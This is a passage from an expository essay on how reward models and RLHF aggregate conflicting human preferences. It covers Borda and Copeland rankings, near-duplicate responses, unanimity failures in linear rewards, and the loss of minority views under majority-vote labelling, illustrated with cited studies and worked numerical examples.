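An exact method exists if someone of every type labels every pair. It relies on a property of the logistic function, σ(t) / σ(−t) = e^t. Suppose three types of user have utility gaps between a and b of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, and choose with η = 1. The average gap favours a, but b wins about 55% of the pooled votes. Now keep only the occasions when all three happen to agree. The odds that they agree on a and not on b are

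[σ(4) / σ(−4)] · [σ(−1.5) / σ(1.5)]² = e^(4 − 1.5 − 1.5) = e,

or about 2.7 to 1. The exponent is the sum of the three gaps, so unanimous votes reveal which response has the higher average. The user with the large gap almost never joins a unanimous vote for b, whereas the other two sometimes join one for a by mistake.

The drawback is that the method uses only the comparisons on which all three types agree, about 4.5% of them here. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

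They also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on unanimous labels ranked 93.9% of test pairs in the order of true average utility, compared with 89.6% for models trained on anonymous labels. For DPO, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. These gains are modest. The researchers also obtained the unanimous labels by redrawing the simulated votes until all three users agreed, which would be expensive and rather odd with real people.

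*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result by assuming more about preferences. It represents each response as a list of numerical features and each person as a list of weights, so that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. If developers can choose which comparisons to ask for, one comparison per person is enough to find a response with nearly the highest average utility. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the model assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, which excludes the possibility that one person cares ten times as much as another about everything.

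One comparison per person still can't show how unequally a response distributes utility, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one produce the same votes, as Halpern and colleagues note. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of preferences in their model. A single comparison also reveals it if people answer only when their preference is strong. Developers could then, for example, choose the response with the highest average utility after subtracting a penalty for inequality.

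Other methods can get more information from each person. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal how their preferences for different responses are correlated, which pairwise comparisons can't. Halpern and colleagues also mention research on response times, which can indicate how strongly people feel.

Methods that infer intensity from noisy choices assume that people choose more reliably when they care more. This is plausible for many choices, but not for the clumsy sentence in the running example. All 100 annotators prefer B to C, and would presumably do so every time, because the flaw is easy to see, which doesn't make it important. Conversely, a student might be unsure which of two financial-aid answers is better even though a lot depends on the choice.

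### Should intensity count?

The best-known argument for counting intensity is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it as follows. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles follow the standard rules of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. Suppose also that society's preferences treat everyone symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. Shirali and colleagues add an argument specific to preference learning. Choices reveal only the gaps between a person's utilities, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities has no observable effect. Such a change does not affect the ranking given by a weighted sum, but it may affect the ranking given by another rule, such as maximising the utility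 of the worst-off person. They conclude that only weighted sums give a well-defined target, and that equal weighting is the natural choice.

Neither argument shows how to put different people's utilities on the same scale. If one person's utilities all doubled, that person would still make the same choices between gambles but would count twice as much in the sum. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. One solution is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. The Pell Grant example has only two responses, so this would give 80% of customers a full unit of utility for leaving the paragraph out and 20% a full unit for including it, and the majority would win again. The judgment that low-income students have more at stake has to rest on other information, such as what college costs.

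One could therefore defend percentiles as a way of giving everyone an equal say. Each person's rankings cover the same range, so nobody gains influence by having more intense feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise Borda for neglecting low-income students, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the algorithm added up utilities, a few users who are outraged by any mention of a rival religion could outweigh a large majority of mildly interested readers.

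Counting intensity would also reward exaggeration. If developers averaged people's ratings, anyone who wanted more influence could give the top rating to their favourite response and the bottom rating to everything else. Comparisons limit this exaggeration, although people can still misreport their rankings under Borda.

These are good reasons to be careful about self-reported intensity, and an equal say seems fair for questions of length or format. But the reasons are weaker when there is independent evidence that some people have much more at stake. Even without a precise scale of utility, we can tell that finding out about financial aid can matter more than skipping a paragraph. A developer with such evidence could give the higher-stakes comparisons extra weight and explain why.

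Maskin's defence of Borda takes a middle position by inferring intensity from the number of options someone ranks between two others. The percentile identity shows when this number is good evidence of intensity. The gap between two responses' percentiles is roughly the share of the pool that the person ranks between them. If the person's utilities are evenly spaced across the pool, percentiles match utilities exactly, except for the person's overall scale. In the running example, C's position between B and A correctly suggests that the 45 strongly prefer B to A in Profile I, where the utility gap is 1, but misleadingly suggests the same in Profile II, where the utility gap is only 0.2.

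Under the right conditions, Borda could even rank the response with the Pell Grant paragraph above the one without it. Suppose the pool contains ten responses, and the 80% of customers with high incomes rank the response without the paragraph just one place above the response with it. The other 20%, who have low incomes, rank the response with the paragraph first and the one without it last, nine places apart. For every 100 customers, the high-income group gives the response without the paragraph a lead of 80 × 1 = 80 points, but the low-income group gives the response with it a lead of 20 × 9 = 180 points, so the response with the paragraph comes out ahead. If the low-income customers placed only two responses between them, that lead would shrink to 20 × 3 = 60 points and the response with the paragraph would lose. The low-income customers' stakes are the same in both cases, and only the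 other responses in the pool have changed.

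## What besides people's votes shapes the learned ranking?

The Borda scores depend on the pool of responses, which annotators don't choose. Developers usually sample it from language models. In the running example, the short answer A beats the long answer B when the pool contains only those two, but adding C, the clumsy paraphrase of B, puts B first.

How common C is in the pool also matters. Against A or B, A does five percentage points better than B does (counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie). Against C, A does 45 points worse, because A wins only 55% of the time and B always wins. If C makes up a share c of the pool, A's lead over B is therefore

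0.05 × (1 − c) − 0.45 × c = 0.05 − 0.5c.

A ranks first when C makes up less than 10% of the pool, and B ranks first when C makes up more. A bad paraphrase of A would have the opposite effect. If the pool holds a bad paraphrase of each answer, and everyone ranks each paraphrase just below its original, A's win rates against the other three responses add up to 2.10 and B's to 1.90, so A, the short answer, ranks first again.

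### Near-duplicates

Voting theorists call a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. B and C are clones. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding or removing clones should not change an election's result, except by replacing one clone with another as the winner. Conitzer and colleagues pointed out, in a discussion of chatbots, that Borda fails this requirement.

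The problem is especially likely with generated text. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer to a prompt. It can produce each kind in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions in the data depends on how developers sampled and filtered them as well as on what people like. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

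Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's requirement to reward models. They represent each response as a point in space by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the scores of the two differ by at most δ and no existing response's score changes by more than δ. The definition assumes that the data contain the true win rates, so sampling error can't cause a failure. It is stricter than Tideman's requirement because it covers every score, not just the winner.

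Bradley–Terry fitting fails the test even when the new response is an exact copy. The counterexample of Procaccia and colleagues has three responses, called I, J and K here. I beats J 64% of the time, J beats K 64% of the time, and K beats I 55% of the time. With self-comparisons counted as ties, each response's win rates add up to 1.59 for I, 1.50 for J and 1.41 for K. Adding a copy of K counts each response's result against K twice. J gains 0.64 from this and I gains only 0.45, so J moves ahead by 2.14 to 2.04, even though annotators still prefer I to J 64% of the time.

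### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a modified loss that multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of its two responses. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies share the same region of that space, so adding one barely changes their combined influence. The fitted scores then rank responses in a weighted Borda order, in which results against isolated responses count for more.

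Their illustration places three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the one at (1, 1), changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the response at (1, 1) had alone.

They also tried the method on text. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions that emphasised romance scored highest on average in the original data, but those that emphasised art scored highest after near-copies were added. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues present this as one case where clones cause trouble and make no claim about how often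 this happens in practice. They add that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

The weighted loss doesn't reliably remove C's influence in the running example. The guarantee assumes that each annotator values nearby responses almost equally, which would make choices between them close to 50–50, but all 100 annotators prefer B to C. If A has a weight of ½ and B and C have ¼ each, B's weighted win rate is 0.600 and A's is 0.525, so B still ranks first. The earlier formula also applies to these weights, so A ranks first only if C's weight is below 0.1.

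Neighbours can also divide their territory unevenly. In the unit square, the response at (1, 1) gets a weight of 0.025 and its near-copy gets 0.395. If B and C divided their territory like this, A would rank first if C had the small share, and B would rank first if C had the large one. The choice between a short answer and a long one would then depend on which way a clumsy sentence happens to move a text in an embedding.

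### When are two responses the same?

C arguably shouldn't count as a duplicate, since everyone can tell it from B. If so, distance in an embedding is not enough to identify duplicates. More generally, Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to an embedding, a distance measure and a space of possible responses, all of which someone has to choose.

The college-admissions chatbot shows why this choice can favour some people over others. Two long answers about paying for college might be identical except for one sentence about the Pell Grant. An embedding that mainly reflects topic and style would place them close together. Most customers might consider them practically the same, but for a low-income student that sentence may be the most useful part. A method that treats the two answers as one gives less weight to the very comparison on which this student's preference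 differs from most other customers'.

Developers also choose the space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues show that their weighted loss approximates the loss that developers would get by comparing every response in the space and counting all regions equally. In the main Paris experiment, the space was a cube in the embedding's coordinates, much of which may correspond to text that nobody would write. A developer could instead count responses in proportion to how often the model writes them, on the grounds that users will see those responses. Common paraphrases would then keep their extra influence. Both approaches are technically sound, but they can favour different annotators given the same votes, so choosing between them meets the working test for a normative commitment.

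The theory assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice a new response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single candidate. This would provide more votes per candidate, but developers would again have to decide which differences to ignore.

### When every score depends on the same weights

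So far each response has had an independent score, but a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can score text that no annotator has seen. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's numerical features. Developers can build such a model by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with a linear layer and fitting that layer, though they often train the features as well.

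Independent scores can't override a unanimous preference. If every annotator ranks response y above response z, then y does at least as well as z against every other response and beats z directly, so y has the higher Borda score. Economists call this property Pareto optimality or unanimity, and Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule has it.

Shared weights remove this guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can score z above y even though every annotator prefers y. The same holds for any convex loss that never falls as the error grows, including hinge loss and the others in common use, except for trivial losses that don't penalise errors. The paper also proves that these methods can fail majority consistency, which requires the reward to follow the majority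 in every pair whenever a linear reward can do so.

A small example based on their construction has four responses, each described by its length and warmth relative to response R. Two thirds of annotators like both qualities but give warmth ten times as much weight as length. The other third dislike length and don't care about warmth. Everyone always chooses the response they value more.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Utility to the two thirds | Utility to the one third | Fitted score |
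|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 12 | −2 | 0.81 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 11 | −1 | 0.59 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.014 |

Everyone prefers S to R, the majority because it is slightly warmer and the minority because it is slightly shorter. But Bradley–Terry fitting gives length a weight of about 0.213 and warmth a weight of about 0.380. S loses 0.021 for being shorter and gains only 0.008 for being warmer, so it scores below R.

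The fitted weight on length is positive because P and Q are equally warm and two thirds of annotators choose P, the longer one. The comparisons of P or Q with R or S reveal little about which quality matters more, since the warmer response is also much longer. Only the comparison of R with S shows that the majority would give up length for warmth, and it has little effect on the fit because the two responses are so similar. With the majority's weights of 1 and 10, the model would predict that S beats R 52% of the time. With the fitted weights it predicts just under 50%, which is hardly worse. But with the majority's weights the model would also predict that P almost certainly beats R, when a third of annotators prefer R. Correcting that error reduces the loss far more than ranking S above R would.

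*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the learned weights to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, the loss heavily penalizes a very large score gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, then have the most influence on the weights. The learned ranking can therefore contradict a unanimous preference about a small or unusual difference.

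In the comparison between R and S, the reward model gives a higher score to the response that every annotator likes less. This is an error, since the annotators have no conflict over this pair for the model to settle. A developer would want to fix it, but how to do so is less clear, because a change that corrects this pair can also change the ranking of pairs on which people disagree.

### Larger models and different data

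Ge and colleagues show that a loss based only on the majority's choice in each pair satisfies majority consistency. But they also prove that every linear method that uses only those choices sometimes violates unanimity, because the majority's choice is the same whether or not everyone agreed.

As a remedy, Ge and colleagues propose building the ranking one place at a time. At each step, the method takes the responses that some linear reward could rank next without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes. This satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that a linear reward can represent each annotator's ranking. It also replaces the usual loss with a long series of optimisation problems, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical.

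Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model grows, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore satisfy unanimity on any particular list of responses, but for each fixed model there is a longer list on which unanimity can fail. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that this extends to deep networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

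Hollender and Kraiczy also consider changing the data. Subtracting one response's features from another's gives a difference with a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, then fitting a linear reward with any of the usual convex losses respects unanimity, as long as at least two annotators have different preferences. This holds even for pairs that nobody compared. If the lengths vary, covering all directions evenly isn't enough. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, and Hollender and Kraiczy propose reweighting them to come closer, but haven't yet tested this.

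In the four-response example, rescaling all six differences to the same length before fitting, while changing nothing else, gives weights of about −0.5 for length and 2.1 for warmth. S now ranks above R, as everyone wants, but Q now ranks above P, although two thirds of annotators prefer P.

Majority consistency can fail even under the ideal conditions that guarantee unanimity. (A paper by Dong and colleagues, discussed below, credits Hollender and Kraiczy with restoring both properties, but Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem covers only unanimity.) Hollender and Kraiczy question whether failing majority consistency is a defect. Suppose annotators fall into two groups with different priorities. Under majority consistency, the reward would have to switch completely from one group's priorities to the other's as the first group shrank from 51% to 49%. Developers might reasonably prefer a mixture.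 Departing from a majority also benefits somebody, unlike reversing a unanimous preference. Borda departs from majorities even when every response has its own score.

Rescaling also works against the remedy for clones. R and S are near-duplicates, so the weights of Procaccia and colleagues would reduce the influence of the comparison between them. Rescaling instead raises that influence to the level of comparisons between very different responses. There is a good case for this when people care about the small difference, as they do here, but if the responses differ only in punctuation, it could make a trivial preference affect how the model ranks everything else.

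### How often does this happen?

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, work out when a linear reward can satisfy a given set of preferences. Their test uses the winner's features minus the loser's for each preference. If some of these differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero, no linear reward can satisfy all the preferences, because the corresponding differences in reward, multiplied by the same numbers, would also add up to zero and so couldn't all be positive. Otherwise, some linear reward satisfies them all. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can't rank the middle one first.

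Barring coincidences in the features, a linear reward with at least m − 1 features can give m responses any scores, and therefore any ranking, so the idealised Borda result applies and unanimity is safe. A typical embedding has hundreds of features, which is plenty for a few answers to one prompt but may not be enough for a reward model, which uses the same weights for thousands of prompts.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured the problem in a public dataset of group deliberations, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each topic. They sampled 500 topics and represented each of the 2,000 statements with 768 features from an existing embedding model. They compared standard Bradley–Terry fitting with their own method, which adds a temporary adjustment to each statement's linear score. The method penalises both the adjustments and any comparisons that the linear score gets wrong,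 and it uses only the linear score for new text.

| Preferences that the linear reward reversed | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

A fully fitted Bradley–Terry model with independent scores would reverse none of the unanimous preferences, so the 2.24% suggests that shared weights can cause such reversals. The 22.71% is harder to interpret, because Borda would go against some majorities even with independent scores. The new method does much better partly because its objective directly penalises these reversals, and the figures describe the comparisons that the researchers used for fitting. Unanimity is also much easier to reach among five people than in a large population. The experiment shows that violations occur with real text and preferences, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in commercial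 reward models, which are much larger and often learn their own features.

### What finer features reveal

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people feel differently about. The other comes from pooled preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as majority cycles. Adding finer features reduces the first part but can increase the second.

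In their example, annotators prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one. If the features can't distinguish X from Z, the model must give both the same score and predict an even split between them. If the features separate all three, the model can give each its own score, but no set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The best fit is a three-way tie in both cases, so the additional features change the explanation for the error without reducing it.

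Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the loss from missing distinctions fell and the loss from inconsistent preferences rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This is weaker evidence for using fewer features than it might seem. If the finer features include all the coarser ones, and the reward can be any function of them, then every earlier reward is still available and the best achievable loss can't rise. A higher total must come from the way the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards, or from finer features that lost some of the earlier distinctions.

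Coarse features can make a reward model look more consistent by hiding a disagreement. If the features didn't distinguish a financial-aid answer that mentions the Pell Grant from one that doesn't, both would get the same score however strongly students preferred the first. Training on that reward would leave the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy.

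## Does majority-vote labelling erase minority views?

Developers can also remove disagreement before they fit a reward model. When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, developers commonly keep only the majority label, so votes of 55–45 and 100–0 produce the same training example. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or reduce several annotators' labels to one consensus label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority.

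Suppose 100 annotators judge every pair in a dataset and the same 45 are outvoted on every one. Majority-vote labelling then produces the same dataset as it would if all 100 agreed with the 55. No later step can recover the minority's views from that dataset, even though those views were consistent and held by nearly half the group.

Majority-vote labelling can erase majority views too. In the data behind *Hidden Consensus*, annotators could select several responses to a prompt. On 79% of prompts, more than one response reached the majority threshold, so keeping a single winner would discard at least one response with majority support.

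### From Borda to Copeland

Keeping only majority labels also changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. In the proof of the Borda theorem, the votes affect the fit only through each response's total win rate. With majority labels, every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of head-to-head majority votes it wins. By the same proof, the scores then rank responses by that number, which is the Copeland rule. In the running example, A (the short answer) beats both other responses, B (the long answer) beats only C (its clumsy version), and C beats neither, so A moves from second place to first.

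The gaps between scores also change. With the usual penalty on extreme scores, A leads B by exactly as much as B leads C, even though A beat B 55 to 45 and B beat C 100 to 0. This matters because policy training responds to the size of the gaps.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proved the Copeland result. The proof assumes that every annotator ranks every response, that no majority vote ends in a tie, and that each response has its own independent score. (It also sets the derivatives of the loss to zero. No finite scores can do this when the majority labels contain no cycle, as here, but the penalty on extreme scores fixes the problem.) The independent scores matter because a linear reward fitted to majority labels can reverse a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues showed.

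Xiao and colleagues also prove a result about the standard loss that seems to conflict with the Borda theorem. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, possibly a different annotator for each pair. Under this assumption, if one response wins all its comparisons, standard fitting ranks it first, and if some ranking agrees with every label, fitting returns that ranking. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice, although it fails both tests in general.

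The two theorems are compatible because, with one label per pair, every win rate is already 1 or 0, so the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. But the guarantee applies only to the labels developers collected, which can differ from the majority preferences of the people they could have asked. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the running example, A wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). B comes first 45% of the time, and in the other 25% the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. So B is more likely than A to come first, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the 100 annotators.

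When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in the InstructGPT project, the guarantee is only that the fitted model reproduces that person's ranking. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts labelled by different annotators, and pooling their labels again produces a Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", since it arises only because collecting a second label for each pair would cost more.

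### Errors and minorities

Majority voting is usually meant to remove careless errors. If each annotator independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time on a panel of three and about 6% on a panel of five. The arithmetic is the same if nobody makes mistakes but 20% of people hold a different view. The table gives the share of items on which the minority view wins when each item gets a new random panel.

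| Annotators per item | Smaller side is 20% | Smaller side is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| 19 | 0.2% | 32.9% |

Three-person panels halve the influence of a 20% minority but barely reduce that of a 45% minority. Suppose the choice between A, B and C comes up for many prompts, and a new panel of three people judges each pair. A then wins about 57% of the majority labels against each of the others, for a total of 1.15. B's total is 1.43, so B still ranks first. A overtakes B only when the panels have 19 or more members. The complete erasure described earlier requires very large panels, or the same few people voting on every item.

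The case for majority labels is strong. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling text with several language models, uses majority voting because it is simple and needs no training data. The paper also cites studies in which majority voting beat more complex statistical methods for pools of 10 to 20 fairly reliable annotators.

Majority rule is also fair in a precise sense. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and ensures that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. Anyone who overrides a 55–45 vote has to justify giving the minority's votes more weight.

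Majority labels from the whole group also put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, so the result depends less on which responses happen to be sampled. Adding the clumsy C to the pool moved B ahead of A under Borda, but with majority labels A comes first however many clumsy versions of B the pool contains.

Some tasks need a single answer. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, a single label is appropriate when guidelines prescribe one interpretation, but counterproductive when they are meant to capture the diversity of people's judgments. A company with a written policy against threats of violence, for example, wants annotators to apply the policy rather than judge whether it is a good one.

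Careless errors are a weaker reason to use majority voting for reward models than they appear to be. If every label has the same chance of being a misclick, all win rates move towards one half by the same proportion, so the Borda order stays the same. With a 10% chance of a misclick, the Borda totals for A, B and C change from 1.10, 1.45 and 0.45 to 1.08, 1.36 and 0.56. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that majority voting itself assumes equally reliable annotators who make errors uniformly at random. Under those conditions, a developer with enough labels can get the right order without majority voting. It is more useful when each label has to be right on its own, as in a test set.

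The fairness argument for majority rule is strongest when people lose some votes and win others. Majority rule is harder to justify to someone who loses every time, especially if the votes are about content that mainly affects them.

### Telling error from disagreement

Whether to remove dissent depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Annotators may misunderstand the task, which calls for better training; the guidelines may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer ones; or people may have different values, which calls for deliberation. A majority vote treats all three alike. The causes overlap, since clarifying an ambiguous guideline often means choosing between values.

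The most direct way to test whether disagreement reflects settled views is to ask the same people again, since people with settled views will repeat their answers and people who choose at random often won't. Asking more people is less informative. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites earlier research on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. The disagreement therefore wasn't an accident of a small sample, but inconsistent raters would also produce a persistent split.

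Another way to tell a difference in outlook from a random slip is to check whether the dissent is predictable, since an annotator's background or other labels can help predict the former but not the latter. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data with known right answers, it recovered those answers better than traditional aggregation did. On real data, the result would depend on recording the background characteristics that matter.

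*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) combines these ideas by dividing the variation in labels into four parts: how hard an item is for everyone, how strict an annotator is in general, how particular annotators react to particular items, and how the same annotator varies from one occasion to another. According to the paper, a single true label is defensible when differences between items dominate. In its own data, much of the variation came from particular annotators reacting differently to particular items, which suggests that one label per item would lose real information.

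Predictable dissent can still be a mistake. Oesterling and colleagues describe annotators who are supposed to rate only a chatbot's reply but also rate the user's message. Such an annotator will dissent consistently and would pass both tests. The researchers therefore fit a small set of readable rules to each annotator's labels, so that a developer can check what the annotator is responding to.

Annotators' reasons can provide further evidence about why they disagree. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The researchers compared pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of these pairs, the words both annotators highlighted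 made up more than half of all the words either highlighted. This overlap makes it unlikely that they misread the post, though the researchers acknowledge that three labels per post can't rule out other kinds of noise.

Methods meant to correct for unreliable annotators can further reduce the influence of minority views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes majority voting in which developers give more weight to annotators they estimate to be reliable. If the estimate is based on agreement with other annotators, those who consistently hold a minority view will look unreliable, and their labels will count for even less.

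Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, call this way of treating people the "noisy sensor" fallacy. They reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and conclude that practitioners construct "ground truth" through a series of choices rather than discover it. They also report that annotators often give the answers they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay, so dissent can disappear before anyone counts the votes. The review is a good guide to the case against majority labels, but it is thematic and doesn't estimate how often these labels change what a trained model does.

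### Who loses the vote?

In some datasets, a large share of annotators regularly disagree with the majority label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a dataset of emotions in online comments, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In a sentiment dataset, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 annotators, about a third of the total. Some of these annotators may have been careless, and kappa can be low for a rare emotion even when people mostly agree, so low agreement isn't always a sign of a suppressed opinion.

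Oesterling and colleagues looked for demographic patterns in a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. They fitted rules to the majority label within each group and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The group rules explained fewer of these disagreements for women, white annotators, Generation Z and people with degrees, each the largest group in its category.

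This analysis counts dissent in only one direction, because the rules can label a conversation unsafe but never safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the final model flags anything that any of these groups considers harmful.

Other evidence suggests that a rule that flags whatever any group dislikes could silence the people it is meant to protect. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Half the ratings of each post came from members of the group in question and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic, except when it was about Asian people, where they more often missed harm that members saw. An outvoted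 minority may therefore want less moderation, for example because its members use a former slur among themselves. In that case, the rule would overrule them just as a majority vote would.

### Soft labels and per-annotator models

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option, such as 55% for A and 45% for B. In preference learning, training on soft labels is equivalent to using every annotator's label as a separate training example, so it restores the Borda ranking, with B first again. Using soft labels means assuming that every label deserves equal weight, whether it reflects a considered opinion or a misclick, and that the split within the panel is a good estimate of the split in the population. That estimate is coarse when three annotators choose between two responses, because the only possible splits are 3–0 and 2–1.

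Soft labels preserve the number of dissenters but not their identities. If every vote is 55–45, the soft labels are identical whether the same 45 people lose each time or the losses rotate so that everyone wins 55% of the time.

A per-annotator model learns to predict each person's labels separately, which keeps the information that majority voting discards. It assumes that people have stable views, that the dataset shows which labels came from the same person, and that each person has labelled enough items for the model to learn from. The model only postpones aggregation, because a system that has to give one answer must still combine the predictions.

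*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) made an influential early case for such models. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. It compared two versions of BERT, an early language model. One was trained on the majority labels, while the other had a separate output for each annotator and took a majority vote of the outputs. The version with separate outputs predicted the majority label better, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) Separate models for each annotator scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled few posts.

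Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent because different panels can reach opposite verdicts on similar posts, while each person's labels follow a pattern. The results were less clear on a dataset of emotions, where the model that predicted each annotator's labels did better on two of six emotions, or four of six after the researchers dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer. But that model better predicted which texts people would disagree about, which could help a moderator decide what to review by hand.

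These scores measure success at predicting the majority label. They show that dissenting labels contain useful information, but not that dissenters gained any influence over the final answer, which still came from a majority vote.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. They grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained on each group's labels, which helps when some individuals have labelled too little to model separately. In hate-speech datasets covering 13 languages, the average F1 score rose from 61.2 with majority labels to 73.9 with the best of their methods. Again, the final prediction was a majority vote and the target was the majority label. The baseline also looks unstable, because the paper gives it two scores for sentiment in Yoruba, 51.9 and 21.9.

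Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, tested soft labels on four tasks and also measured how closely the predictions matched the actual split among annotators. Soft labels did better on this measure in every task, as expected, since they train the model on that split. On the Gab posts, one language model's F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless posts, rose from 48.6 with majority labels to 72.3 with soft labels. However, a program that called every post harmless would score about 47.8, so the model trained on majority labels had hardly learned to detect hate. In a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, where annotators disagreed less, the same model scored higher with majority labels (61.2) than with soft labels (49.0).

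Muhumuza and colleagues also checked how often predictions matched the dissenters' labels. They trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain and tested them separately on posts with unanimous labels and on contested posts.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous posts: matches the label | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
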